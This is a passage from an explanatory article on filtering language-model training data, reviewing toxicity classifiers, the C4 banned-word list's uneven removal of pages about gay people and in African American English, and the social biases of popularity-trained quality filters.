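|---|---|---|
| Remove the page after one flag | 39% chance of removal | over 99.9% chance of removal |
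| Remove the page after three flags | 1.4% chance of removal | 96% chance of removal |
| Remove only flagged sentences | loses 0.5 sentences on average | stays, with about five hateful sentences |

Requiring three flags looks by far the best in this example, though it would keep a page with a single vicious sentence. Deleting sentences has another drawback, which the table doesn't show. It can remove the quotation from a news report but leave the reporter's comment on it, or remove an insult but leave the reply.

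Real errors aren't independent. If a classifier is oversensitive to sexual vocabulary, its false flags will cluster on pages about contraception or sexual health. Suppose those pages are 5% of all clean pages, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of their sentences and none elsewhere. The overall error rate is still 0.5%, so it doesn't reveal the clustering. But the one-flag rule now removes only about 5% of clean 100-sentence pages, instead of the 39% expected with independent errors, and that 5% includes practically every page on these subjects.

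### Asking a language model what comes next

Ngo and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, tried a method that needs no rated comments. They wrote "trigger phrases", short statements of views they wanted to remove. One, meant to typify white supremacist rhetoric, was "Social justice warriors hate the white race." They then put a trigger phrase after the opening of each document and had a language model calculate how likely the phrase was to follow. Such a sentence should be more likely after the opening of a white supremacist's blog post than after the opening of a recipe.

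The score is log *p*(*t* | *d*), the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a trigger phrase *t* following a document's opening *d*. The filter uses the document's highest score across all trigger phrases. After applying a word list, Ngo and colleagues removed documents that scored above −4.0, which was another 3.7% of the data. The −4.0 is presumably an average per token, equivalent to a loss of 4.0, because a ten-token phrase could reach a total of −4.0 only if the model gave each token a probability of about 67%.

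Eleven of the company's staff checked the method by reading samples. They judged 9.4% of the high-scoring documents proposed for removal harmful, compared with 0.7% of those proposed for keeping, so the score clearly helps identify harmful text. But 83% of the documents proposed for removal were harmless, and another 5.9% described hateful views neutrally or argued against them. The filter would have discarded almost nine harmless documents for each harmful one. An article refuting a racist claim is at particular risk because the claim would naturally follow it.

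The method scores a whole document by its opening, since the excerpt and phrase together could total at most 384 tokens. The results also depend on the scoring model's size and training data. Ngo and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and found that much smaller ones didn't reliably pick out relevant text. Phrases about politics worked better than phrases about sexism or homophobia, perhaps because the training data contained so much news.

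The method's main attraction is that a developer can change its target by writing a new sentence, whereas Perspective's users have to accept Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Perspective would have kept most of the text that the method removed. Ngo and colleagues also recognised that this flexibility is dangerous, because a government could use the method to remove its critics from a training set.

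### Text about a harm and text that does harm

Some newer classifiers are designed to distinguish pages that discuss a harm from pages that are themselves harmful. Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft built HarmFormer to do this. It labels each page Safe, Topical or Toxic for each of five harms: hate and violence, misinformation and other "ideological" harm, sexual content, illegal activity, and self-harm. For example, an article about preventing suicide is Topical, while a page that romanticises suicide is Toxic.

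By the paper's count, 10.6% of FineWeb pages are Topical and 3.9% are Toxic. A filter that couldn't distinguish between them would remove nearly three pages of news, health advice or scholarship for every harmful page.

HarmFormer learned from about 250,000 web pages that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled according to detailed instructions. It reads up to 1,024 tokens, or around 750 words, which is enough for a short article. To check GPT-4o's labels, two experts labelled 491 pages by hand. They agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's Toxic labels (its precision), and GPT-4o found 79% of the pages they labelled Toxic (its recall). Perspective's precision was 80%, but its recall was only 51%.

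HarmFormer's overall scores are similar, with a precision of 88% and a recall of 81%, but they measure agreement with GPT-4o, so they leave out GPT-4o's mistakes. For sexual content, precision was 92% and recall 88%, but for hate and violence they were 59% and 44%. HarmFormer missed more than half of the hateful or violent pages, and about two in five of the pages it flagged as such were not. Most of its false positives were pages that only reported an incident, so the classifier is weakest at telling hate from reports of hate, which is one of the distinctions it was built to make.

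On a public set of short texts from OpenAI, Perspective had higher precision than HarmFormer (82% versus 64%), although HarmFormer found far more of the harmful texts. A developer who mainly wants to avoid removing harmless text might reasonably prefer Perspective, the older tool.

Arnett and colleagues built Celadon for old books and newspapers, which modern classifiers handle badly. One classifier they tested gave higher scores to texts with many capital letters and overreacted to words such as "fear" and "army". Celadon scores a passage from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: bias about race or origin, bias about gender or sexuality, bias about religion, bias about disability, and violence. A passage that mentions a stereotype neutrally can score 0, while a 3 means the passage openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. Unlike Perspective's score, Celadon's scores are meant to measure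 severity.

Meta's Llama 3.1 rated two million passages for toxicity, and the researchers trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. People labelled only 15 passages, which the researchers used to choose the labelling model and refine its instructions. There has therefore been little testing of whether Llama's ratings of nineteenth-century newspapers match a historian's. Celadon's advantage is speed. It rated 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama took 205 minutes.

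The five scores add up to a total between 0 and 15. A total of 7 or more counts as toxic and 4 to 6 as mildly toxic, as does a score of 3 in any one category if the total is below 7. The researchers set lenient limits because historical text is scarce. A pamphlet scoring 3 for racial hatred, 3 for violence and 0 for the rest would total 6 and count as mildly toxic. The researchers keep mildly toxic passages with a warning attached and have a language model rewrite the worst ones, rather than simply deleting what they find.

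### What developers say they do

Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English-language models to find out which methods developers use, and sorted those methods into eight kinds. Some models appear more than once.

| Strategy | What the developers do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Use only trusted collections such as Wikipedia and books | BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet, DeBERTa, ERNIE 3.0, LinkBERT, Vega v2 |
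| Document seeding | Start from chosen pages, such as those with Reddit votes | GPT-3, DSIR, Mamba, MPT-7B, MAmmoTH2 |
| Quality-based | Keep pages that resemble good examples | GPT-3, Gopher, GLaM, Mamba, MAmmoTH2 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text with a high toxicity score | Qwen, Gemma, OLMo, Yi-Lightning |
| Rule-based | Apply word lists or other fixed rules | T5, Falcon, Gemma |
| Address blocklist | Remove listed sites | Falcon |
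| People in the loop | Have people choose sources or label examples | LaMDA, BLOOM, Phi-3.5 |
| Safety policy | Follow the developer's own policy | Gemini, EXAONE 3.5, INCITE, Llama 3 |
| None mentioned | | Alpaca, Claude, GPT-4, Zephyr, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova, Reka |

The table is a rough guide because developers may have used methods it doesn't list. For example, Llama 3 appears only under safety policy, although Arnett and colleagues say its developers also used a blocklist. "None mentioned" means that a model's report doesn't mention filtering, but its developers may still have filtered the data.

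The first three strategies don't look for toxic text, and a popularity-trained classifier evidently can't replace a filter that does. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested whether quality filters remove toxic text anyway. They trained a classifier with OpenWebText as its good examples. It kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged, so it was less likely to remove a flagged sentence than an ordinary one. A classifier based on Wikipedia showed the same pattern, more weakly.

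Stranisci and Hardmeier also say that developers now disclose less about their filters. Developers of early models such as BERT paid little attention to harmful text. Some later teams published their filters along with the results. The paper credits this to a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, though its main example, C4, came out before the critique. Most reports on recent models are vague about filtering. Gemma's, for instance, mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" without naming a classifier or a threshold. According to the paper, developers have turned their attention to making models safer in post-training.

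The newest models in the survey date from 2024, so it can't show what the largest developers do now. Open projects from 2025 and 2026 vary. Olmo 3, FLUX and CuraWeb all use the blocklists mentioned earlier. Olmo 3's developers published removal rates for seven cleaning steps, none of which is a toxicity classifier. The developers of the Hindi collection, however, scored every document for toxicity.

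## What did the banned-word list remove from the C4 corpus?

C4 is the best-documented case of filtering with a word list, because the list and the rest of the cleaning code are public. The list came from Shutterstock, a stock-photo company. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company uses it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. For each word, its staff ask, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", and they call the answers subjective. The collection covers 27 languages, including Klingon, and anyone can propose additions.

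A single use of the word "sex" removed a whole page from C4. Blocking the word from a search box's suggestions does little harm, because a customer can presumably still type it. The English list consists mostly of words for sex acts, body parts and pornography, but it also has slurs for gay and Black people.

Google's researchers made C4 from Common Crawl's April 2019 archive to train T5, a model for tasks such as translation, summarisation and answering questions. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) groups offensive language with placeholder text and source code as content "unlikely to be helpful for any of the tasks we consider". The stated aim of removing it was to make the training set more useful. The paper's other cleaning rules are just as blunt. One removed every page containing a curly bracket, because the character is used in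 code but not in ordinary writing.

### Rebuilding C4 without the list

Google released scripts for making C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published the resulting text, along with a second version made with every filter except the word list. The text that appears only in the second version is what the list removed.

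| Version | Pages | Tokens | Average tokens per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| English pages before other cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion | about 1,270 |
| Cleaned, without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the word list | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

The list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those that remained. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, and some of the targeted material, such as erotic fiction, probably tends to be long.

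The other cleaning rules removed about 700 million pages, far more than the banned-word list did. Dodge and colleagues didn't examine whose pages those were, so their findings cover only a small part of what C4's developers discarded.

### What the removed pages were about

To find out what the list had removed, Dodge and colleagues used a standard clustering program to divide a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary. They weighted each word by TF-IDF, which multiplies its frequency on a page by a measure of its rarity across all the pages. In the usual version, a word that appears on every page gets a weight of zero.

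Sixteen groups were largely sexual, and they contained 31% of the pages. Others were about medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. The paper gives no separate shares for these subjects, so it doesn't show how much medical or legal text the list removed. If the sample is typical, the list removed about 9 million pages in largely sexual groups and 21 million in other groups.

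Those 21 million were not all harmless. The paper's appendix mentions groups of hate speech as well as pornography, and a page of abuse about a politician could easily end up in a political group. A largely sexual group may also include an essay on pornography law. The 31% is a rough estimate of how much of the removed material was sexual, not how much was harmful.

### Pages that mention gay and lesbian people

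Dodge and colleagues also searched for 22 patterns matching words for gender, sexuality, race and religion. For each, they calculated its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with removal:

PMI = log [P(removed | mention) / P(removed)]

If the list removed 7.6% of all pages and 15.2% of the pages containing a certain word, pages with that word would be removed at twice the average rate, and the word's PMI would be 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A PMI of 0 means that pages with the word were removed at the average rate.

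Words for sexual orientation had the highest scores. They included "heterosexual" as well as "gay" and "lesbian", which suggests that discussing sexuality at all made a page more likely to be removed. Words for race and ethnicity scored lower, but the patterns used to find them were loose. The pattern for Black people also matched "black" in "black coffee", and harmless matches like that would partly hide any real association with removal.

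The researchers then read a random sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", apparently 50 for each word. They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating, and the phrase "same-sex" may have triggered the filter. With samples of 50, the true shares could plausibly be from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

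Most of the removed pages in these samples were therefore material the list was meant to filter out, probably because pornographic sites use "lesbian" as a category. But the figures cover only removed pages, so finding the share of harmless pages about gay people that the list removed would also require a sample of the pages that remained.

### Removal by dialect

Since a web page rarely states its author's ethnicity, Dodge and colleagues estimated its dialect instead. They used a program that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and US census figures on race and ethnicity. The program gives each page a probability for each of four varieties of English, and they assigned the page to the most probable one. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

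| Variety of English | Removed by the word list | Share of C4 | Share without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% | about 0.11% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% | about 0.12% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% | about 97.7% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2.0% | about 2.1% |

The list removed pages in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans, at almost seven times the rate for White-aligned English. This is strong evidence of unequal removal, though it depends on how well a program trained on tweets can classify web pages. (The four rates average out at about 6.3%, below the 7.6% in the earlier table, so the two counts must differ in some way.)

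But AAE made up only about one page in 900 before the list was applied and one in 1,400 afterwards, so C4 would have contained little AAE even without the list. The earlier cleaning rules may have removed some, and the program may have labelled edited prose by Black writers as White-aligned because it doesn't read like a tweet. C4 also had few pages from some countries with many English speakers. Just over half its pages came from servers in the United States, and there were about three pages from servers in Nigeria for every 10,000 from US servers, although Nigerian sites often use servers abroad.

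### Why harmless pages contain banned words

A word list does not distinguish using a word from mentioning it. It gives the same result for a man shouting a slur in the street and a newspaper mentioning the slur in a report on his trial. Ngo and colleagues collected news sentences containing words from commonly used lists. One is a hateful demand that gay people keep their "disgusting perversion" in the closet. Two others, which are not hateful, are a question about whether gays and lesbians really lack political power and a description of an urge to shout "fuck" after weeks with the in-laws.

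Sex education and health advice present a different problem, because they do use the banned words in their ordinary sense. A page about contraception has to discuss sex. "Sex" can also mean whether someone is male or female, as it does in discrimination law, reports of drug trials and articles about newborn babies. This second meaning probably explains why the list removed some of the legal, medical and infant-care pages.

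The meaning of a reclaimed slur depends on who is speaking. Dodge and colleagues cite research that people find one such word less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. A filter that uses only the text of a page usually can't determine who is speaking, including when the word appears in a song lyric or a conversation between friends.

Removing a page after a single match made these problems worse. Suppose a filter removed a page only if at least 1% of its words were on the list. It would keep an 800-word health article with three listed words (0.4%) and remove an 800-word pornographic page with 40 (5%). But it would also remove a 300-word song lyric that repeated a slur 12 times (4%). A density rule, like the one used for ROOTS, should therefore keep many health pages but a smaller share of lyrics.

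The word list also affected T5's vocabulary. T5's developers built its tokens from the filtered text, in which "sex" never appeared as a separate word. Dodge and colleagues found that the tokenizer therefore splits "sex" into two tokens, "s" and "ex".

### What the list left in

The banned-word list removed many harmless pages but still left hateful text in C4. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched C4 with a different list of toxic words and found them in only 0.01% of pages, but a classifier flagged 5.75%. The classifier's figure is probably too high, because a single flagged sentence made the whole page count as toxic. Even so, C4 contained 158,000 uses of words that the paper's own list classes as offensive terms for minorities, compared with 47 uses of other offensive words. The English banned-word list evidently removed general obscenity much more thoroughly than insults to minorities.

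Sexual advertising can also avoid the listed words. Stranisci and colleagues quote an advertisement for webcam sex shows that contains none of them.

A word list also can't detect hostile portrayals in polite language. Dodge and colleagues gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering model based on T5, questions such as whether an Arab or a Jewish woman was the bad driver, when nothing in the text indicated either. Across 15 ethnicities, its answers were among the most favourable to Jewish people and the least favourable to Arabs. To see whether C4 could be the source, the researchers counted the positive and negative words in its paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Positive words made up 73.2% of those counted near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". The researchers say they haven't shown that the text caused the model's bias. The gap in positive words also varied by source, from 4.5 percentage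 points in *New York Times* articles to none in articles from Al Jazeera.

### The case for the list

A word list takes almost no compute to run and gives the same result every time. Anyone can read it, object to an entry and measure what that entry removes. Dodge and colleagues could audit C4 so thoroughly only because the list was open to inspection, unlike a proprietary filter such as SafeSearch.

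The most frequent matches in Stranisci and Hardmeier's web sample suggest that the C4 list mostly targets pornography. The list also often agrees with guardrails, which are newer language models that screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Stranisci and colleagues compared four filters, including the C4 list, with three guardrails using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The C4 list scored about 0.5 with two of the guardrails and 0.25 with the third, while the other filters agreed only weakly with all three. These scores measure only agreement between automated systems, and the paper's human annotators would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged.

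A developer with far more web text than computing power might reasonably give up 7.6% of the pages to keep out millions of pornographic ones. This defence is weaker than it seems because, although most of the listed words are sexual, less than a third of the removed pages were in groups of pages that were largely sexual. The losses are also uneven, so a small total loss can still be a large one for a particular group of people.

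Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists on web text. They argue that the missing pages will make models perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they didn't test this by training models with and without the list.

### What later collections did

Google also left out pages with bad words from mC4, a version of C4 in 101 languages described in *mT5* (2020). Shutterstock's word lists cover only 27 languages, so many of the languages in mC4 may have had no list.

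*UniMax* (2023) softened the rule for an updated mC4. It kept a random 0.1% of pages with listed words and dropped from the lists any word that removed more than 10% of a language's pages. In C4, the first change would have restored only about 30,000 of the 30 million removed pages. The second probably matters more, since a word found on a tenth of all pages is unlikely to be used only in pornography. *IT5* (2022) filtered an Italian collection with a hand-picked subset of the Italian and English lists and deleted only the sentences with a match.

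Several developers of English collections dropped the list, some because of Dodge and colleagues' findings. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, cites the removal of harmless text about minorities as its reason for using SafeSearch instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the loss of legal and medical pages as one reason for judging pages only by their web addresses. Its developers blocked 4.6 million sites and looked for suspicious words in addresses. This method would keep a clinic's page about sex as long as the site was not blocked and the address contained no suspicious words.

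For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues replaced the list with classifiers. They note that their classifier for obscene text removes only toxic content that mentions sex, not sexual content in general. *The FineWeb Datasets* tests C4's rules about punctuation, code and page length without the word list, and reports that these rules were enough to match C4's results on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. At least on that test, C4's good performance doesn't seem to have depended on banning words.

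Developers who dropped the list could still be affected by it if they trained on C4. Gopher's developers objected to word lists but still included C4 as a separate component of their training data. The data for Meta's first LLaMA model also included C4. Text from other web collections can make up for some of the missing pages. Dataset developers can also let users choose the filters, as RedPajama v2's developers did by publishing unfiltered text with labels based on C4's rules and others.

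## Whose pages do popularity-trained filters keep?

Several popularity-trained classifiers learned to keep pages similar to ones that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and those users are not typical of the public. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026 and found that 25% used Reddit, with usage differing widely by age, education and income.

| Trait | Higher use | Lower use |
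|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40% | 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | College graduates: 36% | High school or less: 12% |
| Income | $100,000 or more: 36% | Under $30,000: 16% |
| Community | Suburban: 29% | Rural: 16% |
| Party | Democratic-leaning: 32% | Republican-leaning: 20% |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian: 43% | Hispanic: 19% |
| Gender | Men: 27% | Women: 23% |

Reddit's reputation as a male site is partly out of date. Assuming about equal numbers of men and women in the population, the last row implies that 54% of users are men, while *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* quotes 71% for 2016. Men still made up 67% of the Americans who regularly got news on Reddit in August 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). A year later, Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* reported that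 12% of men and 6% of women regularly got news there, which implies the same proportion.

The older figures are the relevant ones for WebText because its links stop in December 2017. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that Reddit's audience has since grown, from 18% of US adults in 2021 to 26% in 2025, although Pew changed how it reached respondents between the two surveys. These figures count anyone who ever uses the site, including people who never vote on links, and exclude users in other countries.

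### What Reddit's users linked to

OpenWebText, the open copy of WebText, contains pages from about 311,000 web domains. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* found that 1% of these domains supply 75% of the documents. The top 3,100 domains average roughly 1,900 pages each, and the rest average six or seven. The BBC and *The Guardian* supply the most, at 1.5% of documents each, followed by *The Washington Post*, *The New York Times* and Reuters.

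The paper describes mainstream news as the overwhelming majority of the collection, but the collection's ten largest domains supply only about 11% of it. Other common sources include sports and technology sites and the blogging platforms Tumblr, Blogspot and Medium. A blogging platform hosts many unrelated writers under one domain, so the collection is less concentrated by author than by domain. Professional journalists are still heavily over-represented, and they are less racially diverse than the US population. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37% of the population but 17% of newsroom staff.

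### Scoring school newspapers

The same researchers used high-school newspapers to find out whose writing GPT-3's classifier would keep. Few web pages say much about their authors, but a school has a known location, and the census describes the people who live there. The researchers collected articles published from 2010 to 2019 by US schools that used the same website template, then dropped schools with fewer than 100 articles. This left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state. The sample probably misses the poorest schools, which may have no website, and the richest, which may have built their own.

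The researchers scored every article with their copy of the classifier. As expected, school articles generally scored lower than professional news, because the classifier had learned from professional news. A profile of a graduating senior, with a favourite memory and advice to drink lots of coffee, scored 0.001. A report on Nike's advertising campaign with the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

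Subject matter had a large effect on the score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and pronouns. Sports pieces scored 25 points higher than food pieces. Writing in the first or second person ("I", "you") lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

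To measure the effect of place, the researchers averaged the scores at each of 968 schools and fitted a linear regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant.

| Difference between two otherwise similar schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban, not entirely rural | +6.9 points |
| All local adults have a degree, not none | +5.9 points |
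| Public, not private | +1.5 points |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |

The differences between schools in the first two rows are larger than those between any real pair. A more realistic comparison might be between a school of 500 students in a county that is 60% rural, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $150,000, and a school of 2,000 in a county that is 5% rural, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $600,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 9 points between them, much smaller than the gap between an opinion piece about Trump and one about food.

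Together, these factors account for 14% of the variation in schools' average scores (R² = 0.14). The other 86% comes from things the regression left out, presumably including what the students chose to write about. A school's location predicts the score of a single article even less well, because articles from the same school vary so much.

Small differences in score can still matter under GPT-3's sampling rule. If both example schools are public and have 16 students per teacher, the regression predicts average scores of about 0.26 and 0.35. The rule would keep an article scoring 0.26 about 0.7% of the time and one scoring 0.35 about 1.1% of the time. It would probably discard both, but it is about 1.6 times as likely to keep the second.

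In every version of the regression, only local education, school size and public status had a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to put down to chance. The evidence that the filter gives higher scores to schools in educated places is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so for schools in rich ones. Home values lost significance when the researchers added each school's racial make-up. The shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect either, while a larger share of Asian students went with higher scores. When the researchers added the 2016 Republican vote share instead, both home values and rural share lost significance. Wealthy, urban and Democratic-voting places overlap too much for a regression on 968 schools to separate them reliably. The advantage of public over private schools is the opposite of what a simple preference for privilege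 would produce.

### Truth, exam marks and Pulitzer Prizes

If the classifier's score measured quality in general, it should at least roughly agree with other judgements of quality. The researchers compared the score with three such judgements.

They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. With so many articles, the test would have detected even a fairly small difference. One article, which claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death, scored 0.93.

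The second comparison used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The correlation between examiners' marks and the classifier's scores was 0.12, so the marks accounted for only about 1.4% of the variation in the scores. The scores depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether students should learn ideas or facts averaged 0.04, so a weak essay on the first question would usually score higher than an excellent one on the second.

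Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than the self-published novels the researchers used for comparison. Some of the prizewinners came from Books3, which supplied a third of the classifier's examples of good text.

OpenAI built the classifier to find text resembling a few chosen collections, not to check facts or judge poetry, so these results aren't malfunctions, but "quality" is a misleading name for the score. The paper's explanation is that every such filter contains a *language ideology*, the sociolinguists' term for shared and often unspoken beliefs about language that people use to justify how society treats it. An example is the belief that edited prose is correct and casual speech is careless. A developer can build this belief into a filter without holding it, by choosing newspapers and encyclopedias as the examples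 of good writing.

The paper acknowledges that the alternatives also reflect language ideologies. White authors, for instance, had won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes by 2016. If no neutral standard exists, a developer can choose text for a stated purpose, but no collection will suit every purpose.

### Ten filters and ten million websites

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of writers than school newspapers do. The researchers found 10.3 million sites in Common Crawl with an "about" page describing the site's owner, and took one other page at random from each. Programs then grouped the sites into 50 topics and extracted the owners' occupations and locations from the "about" pages. The researchers didn't look at race or gender, because people state them less often and a program could easily guess wrong.

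The ten filters were four GPT-3-style classifiers, each trained on different good examples; a program that measured how closely a page's wording resembled Wikipedia's; the length and repetition rules from DeepMind's Gopher; and four language identifiers. For most of the scoring filters, the researchers simulated a strict version that kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages and a lenient version that removed only the lowest-scoring 10%. If a filter treated a group like everyone else, the strict version would keep 10% of that group's pages and the lenient version would remove 10%.

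The strict version is closer to what developers do. DCLM's developers also kept the top 10% of pages. Under the copy of GPT-3's classifier, the top 10% included pages with scores as low as 0.19, and GPT-3's rule would keep a page with that score about one time in 200.

| Good examples | Topics kept most (strict) | Topics removed most (lenient) | Occupations kept most (strict) | Occupations removed most (lenient) |
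|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | News 32%, books 20%, software 20% | Real estate 20%, homes 18% | Game developer 43%, game designer 39% | Home inspector 31%, residential specialist 27% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News 28%, clubs 23%, music 23% | Blogs 21%, furniture and jewellery 20% | Correspondent 32%, mayor 30% | Quilter 25%, home inspector 24% |
| Wikipedia | Research 26%, film 25% | Cleaning and repair 22%, homes 20% | Laureate 35%, soprano 33% | Wedding planner 21%, home inspector 20% |
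| GPT-3's mixture | News 27%, film 24%, books 24% | Homes 21%, real estate 18% | Correspondent 38%, game developer 37% | Home inspector 33%, realtor 24% |

The classifiers mostly keep pages that resemble their training examples. Reddit's users like software and games, and a classifier trained on pages they link to keeps game developers' pages at more than four times the average rate. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, and a classifier trained on it keeps sopranos' pages. All four classifiers keep home inspectors' pages at low rates.

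Pages from sites in the blog group were over-represented at both extremes of the Reddit-trained classifier's ranking, with 18% in the top tenth and 16% in the bottom tenth.

People in more prestigious occupations tended to have higher-scoring pages. The correlation between an occupation's prestige, as rated in a US survey, and its average score was between 0.17 and 0.23 for the four classifiers, so prestige accounts for at most about 5% of the variation between occupations. Pay was not significantly related to any of the four classifiers' scores, though it was to Gopher's rules and to the measure of resemblance to Wikipedia's wording.

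### Individuals and organisations

Lucy and colleagues found that the filters kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations'. They had expected the opposite, since a company can afford an editor. The strict version of the Reddit-trained classifier kept 14% of individuals' pages and 9% of organisations'. For GPT-3's mixture, the figures were 15% and 8%. Gopher's rules, which don't use examples, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'.

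Individuals' sites scored higher than organisations' partly because companies run most of the sites in low-scoring topics such as online shopping. But the difference remained when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Under the Reddit-trained classifier, individuals had significantly higher average scores in 86% of topics. The exception was the classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, under which individuals scored significantly higher in only 32% of topics. Organisations' pages were typically shorter and more repetitive, and had more "words" made of digits or symbols.

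This complicates the finding that formal, impersonal writing scored higher among school newspapers. A travel diary may lose points for using "I", but it still looks more like an article than a company's list of pump specifications does. The classifier compares each page with the rest of the web, which includes a lot of commercial text that few people would call good writing.

### Where a site comes from

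Several of the filters gave low scores to sites from Asia, though the pattern varied by filter. Subject matter partly explains the low scores. In Eastern Asia, 29% of the websites belonged to a topic dominated by manufacturing equipment, and almost every filter scored that topic low.

To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a regression for each filter. The predictors were topic, continent, length, whether the site belonged to an individual or an organisation, and whether it came from one of five mainly English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand). Under the Reddit-trained classifier, a site about news scored 1.16 standard deviations higher than an otherwise similar one about cleaning and repair. The largest difference between continents was 0.11, between the Americas and Asia, which was level with Africa. Topic therefore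 mattered about ten times as much as continent, although all the factors together explained less than 8% of the variation in scores.

Under this classifier, sites from the five English-speaking countries scored slightly lower for being from those countries. When this effect is added to the effect of continent, a US site scores 0.03 standard deviations higher than an African site, and a German site scores 0.09 higher than an African site. These differences are tiny, but they don't fit a filter that simply favors American sites.

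Gross domestic product (GDP) didn't explain the scores either. Across countries with at least 500 sites, it correlated weakly with scores for three of the filters, but the correlation disappeared once the researchers left out China, which has a very large economy and very low scores. GDP measures the size of an economy, not how rich its people are, so a test using income per person could give a different result.

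### Pages in more than one language

The language identifiers showed the clearest disadvantage for Asia. In regressions that controlled for topic, pages from Asia scored lowest of any continent under all four identifiers. Under CLD2, the identifier the Pile's developers used, a page from Eastern Asia was 2.4 times as likely to be removed as one from Northern Europe.

To find out why, Lucy and colleagues ran the identifiers on separate paragraphs. Regions with lower English scores had more paragraphs that the identifiers labelled as another language (average correlation −0.79). Some of the labels were wrong, because an identifier trained on ordinary English prose can mislabel a paragraph full of unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Other paragraphs were in another language, because their writers had switched between languages or printed a translation beside the English.

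Developers usually apply a language identifier to a whole document, which works well if each page is in one language. Suppose a hotel in Taipei describes its rooms in English and again in Chinese, and the page gets an English score of 0.6. It would pass the 0.5 threshold that Meta used for LLaMA but fail the 0.65 threshold that *GneissWeb* (2025) describes for FineWeb, and an English-only collection with the higher threshold would lose good English text. Scoring each paragraph separately could keep the English half, but would separate it from its translation.

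The simulation used a realistic cutoff. For fastText, the identifier FineWeb uses, the lowest-scoring 10% of pages were those below 0.68, close to the 0.65 threshold that several developers have chosen. But the study probably understates the problem, because the researchers had already excluded pages with an English score of 0.5 or less. A page with more Chinese than English might never have entered the sample.

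Language identification is independent of popularity, and a developer could use it with any other filter. But a page by a writer in Taipei or Delhi has to pass both the language test and the popularity test, so a low score on either removes it.

### Is favouring a topic a bias against people?

One could argue that these classifiers aren't biased against anyone if topic explains most of what they do. A Reddit-trained classifier seems to react to the subject of a home inspector's page, and it might give the same person's page about video games a high score. Developers also have legitimate reasons to favor some subjects. Most people would probably accept a model trained on less advertising for cleaning services and more science.

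A filter can treat every page on a subject identically and still remove one group's writing more often. Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages about quilting, 800 of them by women, and 1,000 about game design, 200 of them by women. The rest are by men. A filter keeps 5% of the quilting pages and 40% of the game design pages, whoever wrote them. It keeps 120 of the women's 1,000 pages and 330 of the men's. Within each subject, the filter keeps men's and women's pages at the same rate, but the filtered collection has almost three times as many pages by men as by women.

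Whether to call this bias depends partly on the purpose of the comparison. Testing whether the classifier penalises the way women write requires holding the subject constant. Subject should be left to vary when measuring whose writing the model will learn from, because the groups differ partly in the subjects they choose. For continents, *AboutMe* reports regressions, which suit the first purpose, and raw removal rates, which suit the second.

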